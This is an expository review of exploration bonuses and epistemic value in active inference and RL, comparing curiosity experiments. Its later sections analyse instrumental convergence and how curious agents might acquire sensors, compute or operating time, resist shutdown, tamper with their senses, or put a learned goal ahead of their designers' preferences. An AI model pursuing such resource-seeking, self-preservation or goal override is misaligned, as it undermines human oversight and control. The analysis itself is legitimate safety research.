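If each action pushes the state by a known amount, it moves the centre of the predicted state but doesn't change its variance. When the uncertainty about the current state, the noise in its movement and the observation noise all have a variance of 1, the predicted variance is $v = 2$. A push of 1 and a push of 10 then both have an information gain of $\tfrac12\ln 3 = 0.549$ nats, so epistemic value adds the same constant to every plan. An RL agent with the same information bonus would also have no preference between the pushes. If the pushes are noisy, a noisier one increases the gain, but by the same amount wherever the agent is, so it cannot direct the agent to informative places.

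Actions that multiply the state are different because they also multiply the agent's uncertainty. Multiplying by 1 again gives 0.549 nats, but multiplying by 10 raises $v$ to 101 and the gain to 2.31 nats. An agent that maximizes only information gain will therefore choose the action that makes its own position hardest to predict.

The full expected free energy removes this drive. It can be written as risk plus ambiguity, and the ambiguity here is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ for every action, so only risk can affect the choice. Koudahl and colleagues conclude that the agent is equivalent to one using KL control, an existing method that makes predicted observations match preferred ones.

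Their statement that the epistemic term becomes constant refers to ambiguity. In the pragmatic-epistemic form, actions that multiply the state still differ in information gain, but the entropy of the predicted observations appears in both terms with opposite signs and cancels. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, an article on active inference, similarly describes exploration and exploitation as overlapping, because predictive entropy belongs to both information gain and the match with preferences. In the linear Gaussian case, the agent may still favour varied observations if its preference distribution is broad, but it has no reason to seek a clearer view because its sensor is equally noisy everywhere.

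A sensor that is more accurate in some states than in others would restore the agent's reason to seek information, as the title of *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* suggests. Koudahl and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the model's parameters, so their result does not involve novelty.

### The bonuses compared

| Bonus | What it measures | Response to noise | Does it fade? | Is it a term of expected free energy? |
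|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | How wrong the agent's prediction was | Rewards it, unless the features exclude it | Only where outcomes are predictable | Generally no; the average log error equals salience if the state is fully visible |
| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar an observation is | Loses interest in a coin, but may reward endless new images | Yes, as the predictor learns | No |
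| Visit count or pseudocount | How rarely the agent has seen a state or similar ones | Much the same as random network distillation | Yes, with repeated visits | No; the inverse pseudocount is an upper limit on one kind of information gain |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much several models' predictions differ | Ignores noise that all the models expect | Yes, as the models agree | Novelty, if it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the ensemble represents the agent's belief |
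| Expected information gain about parameters | How much the agent expects to learn about the dynamics | Ignores noise the agent cannot learn from | Yes, if the dynamics are fixed | Novelty |
| Expected information gain about the hidden state | How much the agent expects to learn about the current situation | Depends on whether the model treats the noise as part of the state | Not for good if the state keeps changing | Salience |

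## Experiments with and without the information term

To test whether an information term helps, a researcher should compare two agents with the same world model, planner and reward, only one of which has the term. If one agent also plans further ahead, or has a world model when the other has none, a gap between their scores may be due to that difference rather than the information term.

It is harder to test whether the active inference version helps more than a curiosity bonus. Wei's rewriting of expected free energy shows that an RL agent with the same model, planner and information-gain bonus makes the same choices as an active inference agent if the bonus has the coefficient implied by that agent's preferences and both always take the best option. An experiment could then find a difference only if one of the programs had a bug. Experiments can still compare information gain with a different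 bonus, such as prediction error, or compare the coefficient implied by the preferences with one an engineer has tuned.

### Tasks with few rewards

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, built an agent that minimizes the free energy of the expected future to make predicted observations match preferred ones. The agent uses neural networks to learn a model of its environment, and it prefers plans that it expects to yield both the desired rewards and information about states and parameters. The researchers compared it with a reward-only agent, which ignores information gain, and a variance agent, which seeks rewards and transitions that its model predicts with high variance. The agents differ mainly in how they score plans, so the comparison is close to fair.

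In a version of Mountain Car that gives a reward only at the goal, the information-seeking agent solved the task within a single trial. In Cup Catch, which also gives a reward only for success, all three agents performed about equally well. Tschantz and colleagues suspect that random actions are enough to reach the goal there, so directed exploration helps little. These results fit the usual reason for exploration bonuses, which is that random actions rarely reach the reward in some tasks. One would expect the same pattern from VIME, which Houthooft and colleagues had already used to solve a Mountain Car task with a single reward. The variance agent is the closest the study comes to testing a rival bonus, but the comparison is weak because a model's predictions can vary from noise as well as from uncertainty about how the environment works.

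The other two comparisons change more than the information term. On Half Cheetah, where a simulated robot has to run or flip and receives frequent rewards, the agent needed far fewer episodes than soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that rewards randomness in its agent's actions. SAC learns without a world model, so the active inference agent's world model may explain the whole advantage. On Ant Maze, which gives no rewards, the active inference agent explored substantially faster than one acting at random. This shows that the information term directs exploration, but most of the bonuses RL researchers use should also beat random movement.

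*Scaling Active Inference*, by Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, describes a related agent that differs little from an RL agent in practice. Before each move, the agent draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, scores them, keeps the best 100 and draws new sequences similar to those. It does this ten times, so it scores 10,000 sequences for every action it takes. The score is the predicted reward plus the information gain about the model's parameters. Calculating that gain exactly would take too much computation, because the agent would have to simulate a belief update for every candidate plan. So it samples several sets of parameters and estimates how much of the spread in the predicted states comes from disagreement between them.

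*Scaling Active Inference* replaces the preference distribution with predicted reward because the goal in RL tasks is to get as much reward as possible, not a particular amount. Its experiments also omit salience because the agent can see the state. The result is a model-based RL agent with an information-gain bonus whose coefficient is 1. The paper reports that this agent learned from about a tenth as much experience as strong RL agents without a world model, so the reservation about Half Cheetah also applies here.

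### Curiosity in a maze with changing walls

Tinker and colleagues changed the bonus and kept nearly everything else the same. Their agent is a simulated duck that sees its surroundings as an 8-by-8 image, with a colour and a distance for each pixel. It starts in a T-shaped maze with two exits. The left exit is close and always gives a reward of 1. The right exit is further away, behind an obstacle, and gives either 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that settles for the left exit never finds out that the right one is worth five times as much on average.

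The researchers trained six kinds of agent, 360 of each, for 500 episodes. One had no bonus and another had a bonus for acting randomly. Two had a curiosity bonus, either for prediction error or for hidden-state information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's internal variables. The last two each combined a curiosity bonus with the bonus for acting randomly. All six kinds used the same networks and learning algorithm, and both curiosity bonuses had a coefficient of 1.

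Without distractions, agents with a single bonus chose the better exit at least as often as agents with no bonus, and agents that combined randomness with either kind of curiosity chose it most often. Tinker and colleagues then made the walls near the left exit change colour at random on every step. Agents with prediction-error curiosity did significantly worse, and some walked in circles looking at the walls. Agents with hidden-state curiosity were as successful as before.

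This experiment comes closer than the others on noise to isolating the kind of information that a bonus measures. It supports hidden-state information gain over prediction error under noise that the agent cannot learn to predict. But Tinker and colleagues gave each bonus to the same RL agent with the same coefficient, so the experiment compares two bonuses rather than active inference with RL. They also did not include VIME or ensemble disagreement, which should ignore the changing walls too. They prefer their bonus to one based on a belief about all the weights of a network for a practical reason: theirs assigns a value to each observation with little computation, while the alternative has to examine observations one at a time.

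The size of the bonus may also have mattered. The researchers kept hidden-state curiosity between 0 and 1 at each step but describe no such limit for prediction error. At their discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earned the maximum curiosity bonus forever would collect $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the same as the best possible reward from the right exit, so the limit stopped curiosity from being worth much more than the task. Comparing the two bonuses under the same limit would show how much of the resilience comes from measuring information.

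### An information term with the wrong sign

In *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023), an agent that minimized expected free energy failed at a task that a reward-only agent solved, but we can probably learn little about curiosity from this result. The agent sees an image of a shape and must move it up, down, left or right until it crosses the bottom of the image near the correct corner. Crossing in the middle gives a reward of zero, crossing near the wrong corner gives a negative reward, and failing to cross within 50 steps gives a reward of −1.

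The researchers trained agents with the same networks on five scores, one of which contained only reward. They combined each score with three ways of choosing actions: always taking the best one, sometimes acting at random, and choosing with probabilities that depend on the scores. Only two of the 15 combinations solved the task, and both used the reward-only score. A standard deep RL agent did better than all 15, collecting a total reward of about 50,000 over 500,000 training iterations, compared with about −7,000 for random actions.

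This design satisfies most of the conditions for a fair test, and the result looks decisive. When Champion and colleagues took agents that had trained on reward alone and added just 1% of the information term after 200,000 iterations, the agents collected far less reward. The agent with the full term almost always moved the shape down. The reason is in the formula they used for the score:

$$G(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s' \mid s,a)\,\|\,Q(s' \mid o')\big] - \psi r.$$

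Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the agent's forecast of the next state, $Q(s' \mid o')$ is its belief after it sees the next image $o'$, and $\psi$ sets the weight of the reward $r$. The agent minimizes $G$, so it prefers actions that lead to images that change its belief least. Expected free energy should instead subtract the information gain.

The sign changes because the program averages over different pairs of states and observations than the definition of expected free energy does. The definition pairs each possible state with an observation that state would produce. The program compares one image from the agent's memory with states from the forecast, whether or not those states could have produced that image. The same change reversed the sign in one of the attempts to derive expected free energy.

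An agent with this score has a reason to keep repeating the same action. If it has seldom tried an action, its forecast for that action is poor and the divergence is large, so it avoids the action and the forecast never improves. Moving down repeatedly makes the forecast for "down" very accurate and yields an average reward of zero, because the shape is as likely to be on the good side of the image as on the bad side. Repeating any other action leads to the penalty for running out of time. Champion and colleagues identify this pattern and conclude that the right formulation of epistemic value in deep active inference is still an open question.

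They also tried three variants of the information term. If the agents minimized all the scores, two of the variants also penalize learning. One of these adds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s' \mid o')\,\|\,P(s' \mid s,a)]$ to the score, which is essentially the quantity that Tinker and colleagues reward their agents for increasing. The third variant favours observations that reduce uncertainty. It didn't solve the task either, but in at least one of its runs the training broke down numerically after about 270,000 iterations. The experiment therefore mostly compares agents that ignore information with agents that avoid it, so it is not surprising that the agents that ignore it performed best.

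The formula can also go wrong when the program averages correctly. The agent may work out its belief after an observation from a prior $P(s)$ that differs from its forecast $Q(s \mid a)$. If $P(s \mid o)$ is the belief that results, the computed epistemic value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid a)}\big[\ln P(s \mid o) - \ln Q(s \mid a)\big] = I(S;O \mid a) - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big]\Big].$$

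The last term is a penalty for the mismatch, and it can exceed the information gain. Suppose the forecast gives "left" and "right" equal probabilities, and the agent considers the 80% cue. If the prior also gives them equal probabilities, the computed epistemic value is 0.193 nats. If the prior gives "left" a probability of 0.9, the value is −0.187 nats, although the cue is equally informative under the forecast. Champion and colleagues found this effect in a small example with tables of probabilities. As they shifted the prior, the belief after the observation moved further from the forecast, yet the computed epistemic value fell. When they made the observations less informative, the value fell, as it should.

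Several papers in this literature contain sign errors. The main equation of Tschantz and colleagues has the opposite overall sign to the one needed for the behaviour they describe. The table of bonuses by Tinker and colleagues defines prediction-error curiosity as the log-probability of the next observation, which would reward accurate predictions. Champion and colleagues write that their agent takes the action with the highest expected free energy, but a reward-only agent that followed this rule would seek the lowest reward. The successful runs suggest that the programs did not follow these formulas. A reader therefore has to check an agent's behaviour and code, as well as the name of its objective, to tell whether it sought or avoided information.

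In this experiment, the reward-only agent that sometimes explored by acting at random learned faster than the one that always took the action that looked best. An agent that acted only at random learned to predict its environment better than the agent that solved the task, probably because it saw more varied situations. A correctly computed information term might have provided the same variety with fewer wasted actions, but the experiment didn't successfully test one.

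When the researchers added another network to choose actions, as a complete deep active inference agent requires, all but one of 15 versions crashed, and the other did no better than chance. They also failed to replicate some published results, including those of an earlier deep active inference agent in a simulated environment called Animal-AI. These failures are a reason for caution about claims that such agents balance exploration and reward without tuning.

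### Planning for what the agent will learn

In *Sophisticated Learning*, Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) extend "sophisticated" inference, in which an agent plans by considering how future observations would change its beliefs about hidden states. Their agent also considers how those observations would change its estimates of the model's parameters. It can therefore visit an unfamiliar area because learning where food tends to appear there would help it plan better later.

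The agents foraged on a 10 by 10 grid where the resources moved with the seasons, partly at random. In early trials, when the agents had the most to learn, Sophisticated Learning survived 8.2% longer on average than sophisticated inference and 35% longer than Bayes-adaptive RL. The two active inference agents eventually performed equally well, but Sophisticated Learning reached that level 40% faster.

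Both agents have the information term, and the 8.2% gain comes from better planning by the one that anticipates its own learning. This fits the value-of-information view, but the comparison doesn't test how either agent would perform without the term.

The 35% advantage over Bayes-adaptive RL is more surprising, because that method also plans with the beliefs the agent would have after future observations. If it did so perfectly, no agent with the same prior could collect more reward on average. An active inference agent can outlive the RL agent only if the RL agent's planning is imperfect, the two agents start from different assumptions, or the RL agent's reward is not a good measure of survival. Planning is almost always imperfect in practice, and an information reward may then substitute for the benefits it misses.

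Hodson and colleagues also gave the Bayes-adaptive agent an exploration bonus based on upper confidence bounds, a rule that treats uncertain options as if they were better than their current estimates. Both active inference agents still did better. This is the most direct claim among these studies that active inference outperforms RL with a bonus. However, a confidence-bound bonus differs from information gain and can rank the same actions differently. Showing that the advantage comes from active inference itself would require giving the RL agent the same information gain, search depth and rules for cutting the search short. Hodson and colleagues describe active inference's results in standard machine learning environments as largely comparable to those of other algorithms, and attribute this to the similarity of the underlying aims.

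### A count in place of novelty

Furutanpey and Dustdar's agent PRIME keeps only the novelty term and estimates it from visit counts. It allows a comparison with established RL bonuses. They tested it in two small grids without any task reward. In Butterflies, six butterflies move at random and the agent catches one by entering its cell. In Maze, the agent must follow a fixed corridor to a flag. The agents had 100 steps per episode, and the researchers ran each method 15 times.

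| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best rate of reaching the flag in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0% |
| Surprise minimization | 2.71 | 1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| RL with the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

The Maze column gives each run's best average over 20 consecutive episodes, averaged over the 15 runs. The surprise-minimizing agent receives a reward for staying in familiar situations, which works tolerably when butterflies are moving around it and very badly in a static maze. PRIME did reasonably well in both grids with the same settings, which was the researchers' main aim. So did random network distillation, which was slightly worse than PRIME in Butterflies and clearly better in Maze. The results therefore don't show a general advantage for the bonus that came from active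 inference.

PRIME's lead in Butterflies may also depend on what its bonus counts, which is how often the agent has taken a given action in a given cell with a given number of butterflies left. There are 100 cells and five actions, so the agent has 500 untried combinations when it first reaches a new number of butterflies. The bonus thus gives the agent a reason to catch butterflies, and Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that the falling number of butterflies is the main source of novelty. They leave the butterflies' positions out of the count because the butterflies move randomly, with no parameters for the agent to learn. That is a sound reason, but including the number of butterflies still brings the count close to a measure of progress on the task.

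The table also shows that the details of how an agent estimates information gain predict its performance better than a label such as "information gain" does. Ensemble disagreement and PRIME's count both approximate novelty, yet one agent caught half as many butterflies as the other and reached the flag more reliably. Their gap in Butterflies is far larger than the gap between PRIME and random network distillation, which measures something other than novelty.

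PRIME also used a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 0.99 for the baselines, and after the early part of training it acted at random 1% of the time, compared with 5%. A reward 20 steps away is worth about 12% of an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.9, and 82% at 0.99. The lower factor could easily matter in a long corridor, where it may even have held PRIME back. Furutanpey and Dustdar chose one configuration of PRIME for both grids but left the baselines at their published settings.

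The researchers removed two parts of PRIME to see what they contributed. One was an ensemble meant to measure disagreement between value estimates. The other was a gate that suspends the penalty for unpredictable transitions when the agent expects to learn something soon afterwards. Both removals lowered all the average scores slightly, but most of the differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The measured disagreement was almost zero, so it can hardly have affected the reward directly. If the ensemble helped at all, it must have done so in some other way. Neither change removed the count, so these tests don't show what PRIME would do without its information term.

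By the end of training in Maze, PRIME's rate of reaching the flag had fallen to about 4% of episodes, and the other agents without task reward had declined too. The agent that learned from the task reward kept reaching the flag in 14 of its 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected PRIME's decline, because once the agent has explored the corridor it has no reason to return to the flag. The information-only mouse that found the cue and ignored the cheese had the same problem. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest saving the agent at its best point and then training it on a task, or adding PRIME's reward to a task reward with a coefficient that falls over time, which would make PRIME's reward an ordinary exploration bonus.

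Furutanpey and Dustdar also acknowledge that their experiments don't test whether PRIME ignores noise. The agent removes the butterflies it catches, so the source of randomness shrinks during each episode, and neither grid contains a lasting distraction like the changing walls in the duck's maze. They add that exact counts are practical only in small environments, and they leave a detailed comparison with other methods, using matched counts and an audit of the tuning, to a later study.

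### The evidence for an advantage over an equal bonus

Information seeking helped most clearly where an agent without it would have missed something valuable, such as the reward in Mountain Car or the better exit in the duck's maze. In both comparisons, little differed between the agents except the bonus. Nuijten and colleagues' T-maze is weaker evidence for the benefit of information seeking, because a competent planner would have visited the cue even without epistemic priors.

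None of these experiments isolates an advantage of the active inference version over an equivalent bonus, because each compared it with a measure of a different quantity. Tschantz and colleagues compared it with the variance of predictions, Tinker and colleagues with prediction error, and Hodson and colleagues with confidence bounds. In the comparison by Hodson and colleagues, the planners may have differed too.

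Cooper and Velasquez used the same planner throughout and varied only the weight on information, so they came closer to testing the coefficient of 1 that expected free energy implies. That weight did best in only some of their environments, as one would expect if the information term were a bonus that has to be tuned to each task.

Another kind of matched comparison slightly favours active inference. Hodson and colleagues cite work by Chou and colleagues, who fitted RL and active inference models of similar complexity to observed choices among three options. The models explained the choices about equally accurately, but active inference consistently scored better in a Bayesian comparison. This is evidence about which model better describes a decision maker, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent would collect more reward by using active inference.

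## Whether wanting information leads an agent to acquire resources

In these experiments, curiosity could change where the agents went and what they looked at, but their senses and computing power were fixed. An agent in the wider world might be able to get a better camera, more computers or access to a closed database. These would help it learn, so an agent that values information might seek them even if its task doesn't require them. Arguments that it would do so usually start from a broader thesis about agents with any goal.

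### Instrumental convergence and its critics

According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form. Bostrom calls a means convergent if it would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means, and he lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that there are exceptions. For example, an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it.

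In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources. Whether an agent should pursue a means depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives, and these depend on what the agent wants.

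Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it is more likely to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires unchanged, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement or resources as such. The finished paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, keeps this approach. In reply to a comment on his draft, Gallow adds that the biases can conflict. An early move that gains power opens up more plans, which makes it more likely that one of them suits the agent, but those plans also leave more to chance. He doesn't know which effect is stronger.

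These results weaken the thesis but don't refute it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that the exact force of such arguments "remains under investigation", and note that Gallow assumes total ignorance about the agent's goals. The case for self-preservation may not need a statistical bias. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down too early makes success less likely by definition. The same holds for an agent that still has something to learn.

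### Information as a means and as an end

The case for including information on Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals is stronger than the case for including resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) compares positions by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that an agent could bring about from each. Free information never narrows this range, because the agent can ignore it.

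Information often widens the range of probabilities with which an agent can reach an outcome. If a reward is equally likely to be on the left or the right, an agent without a cue finds it half the time, whichever way it goes. With a cue that is correct 80% of the time, the agent can find the reward 80% of the time by following the cue, 20% of the time by going the other way, or with any probability in between by randomizing. The cue is just as useful to an agent that wants to avoid the reward as to one that wants to find it.

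Money, energy and computing power would also widen the range if they made the agent more effective at everything. But Tarsney calls the argument for resources "a bit more tenuous", because it involves considerable idealization. He adds that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so an agent will rarely face a choice where one option simply offers more than the other. Still, his results show that an agent may accept a small enough loss or risk to reach a better position.

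The value of information measures how much information helps an agent achieve its other goals. An agent with an epistemic value term also wants information for its own sake, so it has a reason to acquire sensors, computing power, time and access even when its task doesn't require them.

Csaky (2026), in the working draft *Artificial Agency Program*, hypothesises that an agent rewarded for learning progress should prefer to relax whichever limit on its senses, memory, computing power or ability to act most slows its learning. He describes this as a pressure towards "capability expansion". His formula subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering, so he expects the agent to improve its abilities only until the penalties outweigh the benefits. He proposes testing this in experiments, and it would count against the hypothesis if agents ignored clearly worthwhile improvements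 or made improvements regardless of the penalties. Csaky welcomes the pressure because he wants AI systems to extend what people can sense, understand and do.

### Leventov's equation of the two ideas

In 2022, Roman Leventov made a stronger claim about active inference, concluding that we can equate instrumental convergence with minimizing expected free energy. His argument depends on how far ahead an agent should minimize it, which the theory does not fix. Leventov suggests that the natural period is the agent's whole life, which for an AI system might have no end. The total would then be infinite, but he thinks the agent could still improve it by learning to plan accurately further ahead and to carry out its plans more effectively. He also suggests that such an agent might come to see itself as a minimizer of free energy and put that goal ahead of the preferences its designers gave it.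 However, he is unsure whether advanced AI systems have to be active inference agents.

Leventov equates two different kinds of thing. Expected free energy describes how one agent with given preferences chooses its plans, while instrumental convergence is a claim about many agents with different preferences. To derive instrumental convergence from expected free energy, one would have to vary the preference distribution and show that the resulting plans still have something in common. Leventov instead relies on the resemblance between an agent that improves its planning and the self-improving agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

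The equation also fails for some preferences. Suppose an agent wants its room to be at 20 degrees, the room is always at 20 degrees, and its thermometer never errs. Risk and ambiguity are both zero at every step, and with a discrete set of readings neither can be negative. The total over any period is therefore zero, and better planning or equipment could not lower it. If the heating might fail, the agent would have a reason to learn about heating and perhaps to store fuel, but that reason would come from its preferences and the threat to them.

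Another problem with the open-ended horizon is that two plans may both have infinite totals. The agent then can't compare them by their totals and needs a further rule, such as discounting. Whether a long effort to acquire resources is worthwhile can then depend entirely on the discount factor. Even if greater capacity would lower the total, Gallow's distinction still applies, because acquiring that capacity has drawbacks of its own.

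Leventov's argument concerns the whole objective, including pragmatic value. One could make the same argument about an RL agent with no curiosity that maximizes reward over an unlimited future. To find out what epistemic value contributes, we need a case where acquiring something helps only with learning.

### A second sensor

Suppose an agent faces $N$ unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and has ten steps. Its sensor reads one bit per step. It can instead spend one step getting a second sensor, and from then on it reads two bits per step. Without discounting, the information it gains is

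$$\min(N, 10) \ \text{with one sensor}, \qquad \min(N, 18) \ \text{with two},$$

because the agent that gets the second sensor has nine steps left to use it.

| Unknown bits | Learned with one sensor | Learned with two | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 10 | 18 | 8 |

With five unknown bits, the agent can learn everything with the sensor it has. With 30, a second sensor yields eight more bits, or 5.5 nats. An agent that can keep adding sensors can spend four steps acquiring them, then use its five sensors to read all 30 bits in the remaining six steps. If the number of unknown bits were unlimited and the agent had 100 steps, it would learn the most by spending about half of them acquiring sensors, reading 2,550 bits instead of the 100 it could read with one sensor. But with 100 steps and only 30 unknown bits, it would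 again have no use for a second sensor.

The number of unknown bits depends on the agent's model as much as on the world. Two agents in the same building may want different things from it if one's model contains five unknowns and the other's contains thousands. A designer who gives an agent a richer model of the world therefore also gives it more reason to explore.

The example also separates wanting information for the sake of reward from wanting it as an end. Suppose only three of the 30 bits matter for the task and the agent knows which three. A reward maximizer reads those three and stops, so it never needs the second sensor, while an agent that wants information as an end wants the sensor for the other 27. If the reward maximizer didn't know which three bits mattered, it might want the sensor too, but only until it had found them.

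Operating time is also a resource. With 30 unknown bits and one sensor, each additional step yields another 0.693 nats, so an agent switched off after ten steps loses information it could still have gained. With five unknown bits, a purely curious agent loses nothing if it is switched off after the fifth step.

Discounting changes the result slightly. With five unknown bits and a discount factor of 0.9, the second sensor is worth acquiring because it lets the agent finish a step sooner. The discounted total is 4.15 bits with the sensor and 4.10 without it. With a discount factor of 0.7, the initial delay matters more and the sensor isn't worth acquiring, since the total is 2.72 bits with it and 2.77 without it. So an agent may acquire a resource only to learn the same information sooner.

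Poor planning can have a larger effect. An open-loop planner counts the same bit as new information every time it plans to read it. If there are five unknown bits, it expects to gain 10 bits from ten steps of reading with one sensor and 18 bits from nine steps with two. It therefore gets the second sensor, even though there is nothing extra to learn.

Now suppose the agent also has preferences. It can spend a step working on its task, and it values each working step $\lambda$ nats more than any other step. The table gives the highest total it can reach with and without acquiring the sensor, again without discounting and with a planner that counts each bit once.

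| Value of a working step, $\lambda$ | 5 unknown bits: with sensor, without | 30 unknown bits: with sensor, without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.47, 5.97 | 12.48, 6.93 |
| 1 | 9.77, 10 | 12.48, 10 |
| 2 | 18, 20 | 18, 20 |

In the last row, the agent works for all ten steps, however much it doesn't know. In the middle row, with 30 unknown bits, it does no work and instead spends the first step getting a second sensor and the other nine reading both. Two sensors yield 1.386 nats per step. A single sensor yields only 0.693, less than work does, so the agent would have kept working if it couldn't get another sensor. It would also work throughout if it had three steps or fewer.

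In the first row, with five unknown bits, the agent gets the sensor even though it would learn all five bits without it. The sensor saves a step, which the agent spends on its task. Getting the sensor therefore serves both the task and curiosity, and an observer could not tell from that action alone which of the two it was for.

### Agents that want only knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes an agent whose only goal is information. It aims to explore its world as fully as possible and needs no reward signal. It is related to AIXI, an idealized RL agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Orseau told Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the original version had the noisy-television problem.

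Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their agent maximizes the information it expects to gain, by the end of its planning period, about which environment it is in. This information gain is novelty if we treat the environment as the unknown parameter. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contrasts this kind of agent with the older kind, which maximizes entropy. An active inference agent with flat preferences, no salience term and the same planner would make the same choices as the newer agent.

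Orseau and colleagues show that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau describes a trap in which every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent whose goal was to predict well might jump into it, because its predictions there would be perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns the trap no value because there is nothing to learn there. Avoiding traps resembles Gallow's bias towards having more choices later, but here it follows from a specific goal. Neither result is about resources, although the reasoning in the sensor example applies to any agent of this kind that plans far enough ahead.

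In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave four idealized agents with different goals a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with anything it chooses. An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show maximum reward. An agent with a goal defined over its observations produces the observations that count as success, and an agent that wants to predict correctly makes its inputs predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing from signals it has written itself.

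Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their programs. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one that only aims to preserve its own program, since its reward is guaranteed as long as the program that controls the box survives. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive so that it can go on learning, but to learn it has to keep dealing with the outside world, at some risk. They mostly offer informal arguments instead of proofs, and conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

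Knowledge seeking is an attractive design if we want the agent to stay interested in the world, because a knowledge-seeking agent can't fool itself. The same property is a reason to expect it to acquire resources, since it has to get its information from outside and more equipment would help. An agent that fools itself has little use for more sensors, though it may still want to protect itself.

Active inference agents seek both preferred observations and information. Because their preferences are over observations, like those of the goal-seeking agent with the delusion box, they could in principle raise their pragmatic value by tampering with their senses, but seeking novelty gives them a reason not to. Seeking salience is less of a safeguard if the agent's model treats random events as hidden states, because the agent could then toss coins just to learn how they land.

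### Exploration that destroys the explorer

Curiosity can also work against self-preservation. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in any computable environment. "Optimal" here means doing as well as possible from the agent's current position, even if its earlier mistakes have made that position bad. They prove that if no course of action in the true environment yields nearly maximal reward forever, then for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either bring it about or lose the ability to do so.

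Cohen and colleagues' proof rests on what they call the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose an agent stopped trying some course of action after a thousand attempts. Its experience would still be consistent with a world in which attempt 1,001 brings maximal reward forever, so an agent that must become optimal in every computable world has to keep trying. If one of the things it tries has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself.

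The theorem covers agents that explore for information, including two that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq. Both explore by maximizing expected information gain, as the knowledge-seeking agent does. BayesExp explores whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected gain. They have only a finite amount to learn, so both explore less and less often, but still too often to stay safe. Reluctance to enter known traps gives them limited protection, because they have to keep testing whether those really are traps.

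The theorem holds for any event, including acquiring resources. If an asymptotically optimal agent keeps having opportunities to take control of a power station, it will eventually either take control or lose the ability to do so, even if it doesn't want electricity. Because the agent tries everything, it will try giving resources away as well as acquiring them.

Active inference agents don't automatically fall under the theorem, because expected free energy doesn't guarantee that an agent eventually becomes optimal. Kandemir and Çelikok showed that an agent with a fixed weight on novelty can permanently abandon the best action. A Bayes-optimal agent can also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives nothing until some unknown time, then 1 forever. At first the agent thinks there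 is a 50% chance that the risky action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the risky action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so it stops trying.

A Bayes-optimal agent may be safer, but it isn't necessarily safe. According to *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the result, how much the agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and it isn't guaranteed to strike the right balance between learning and safety.

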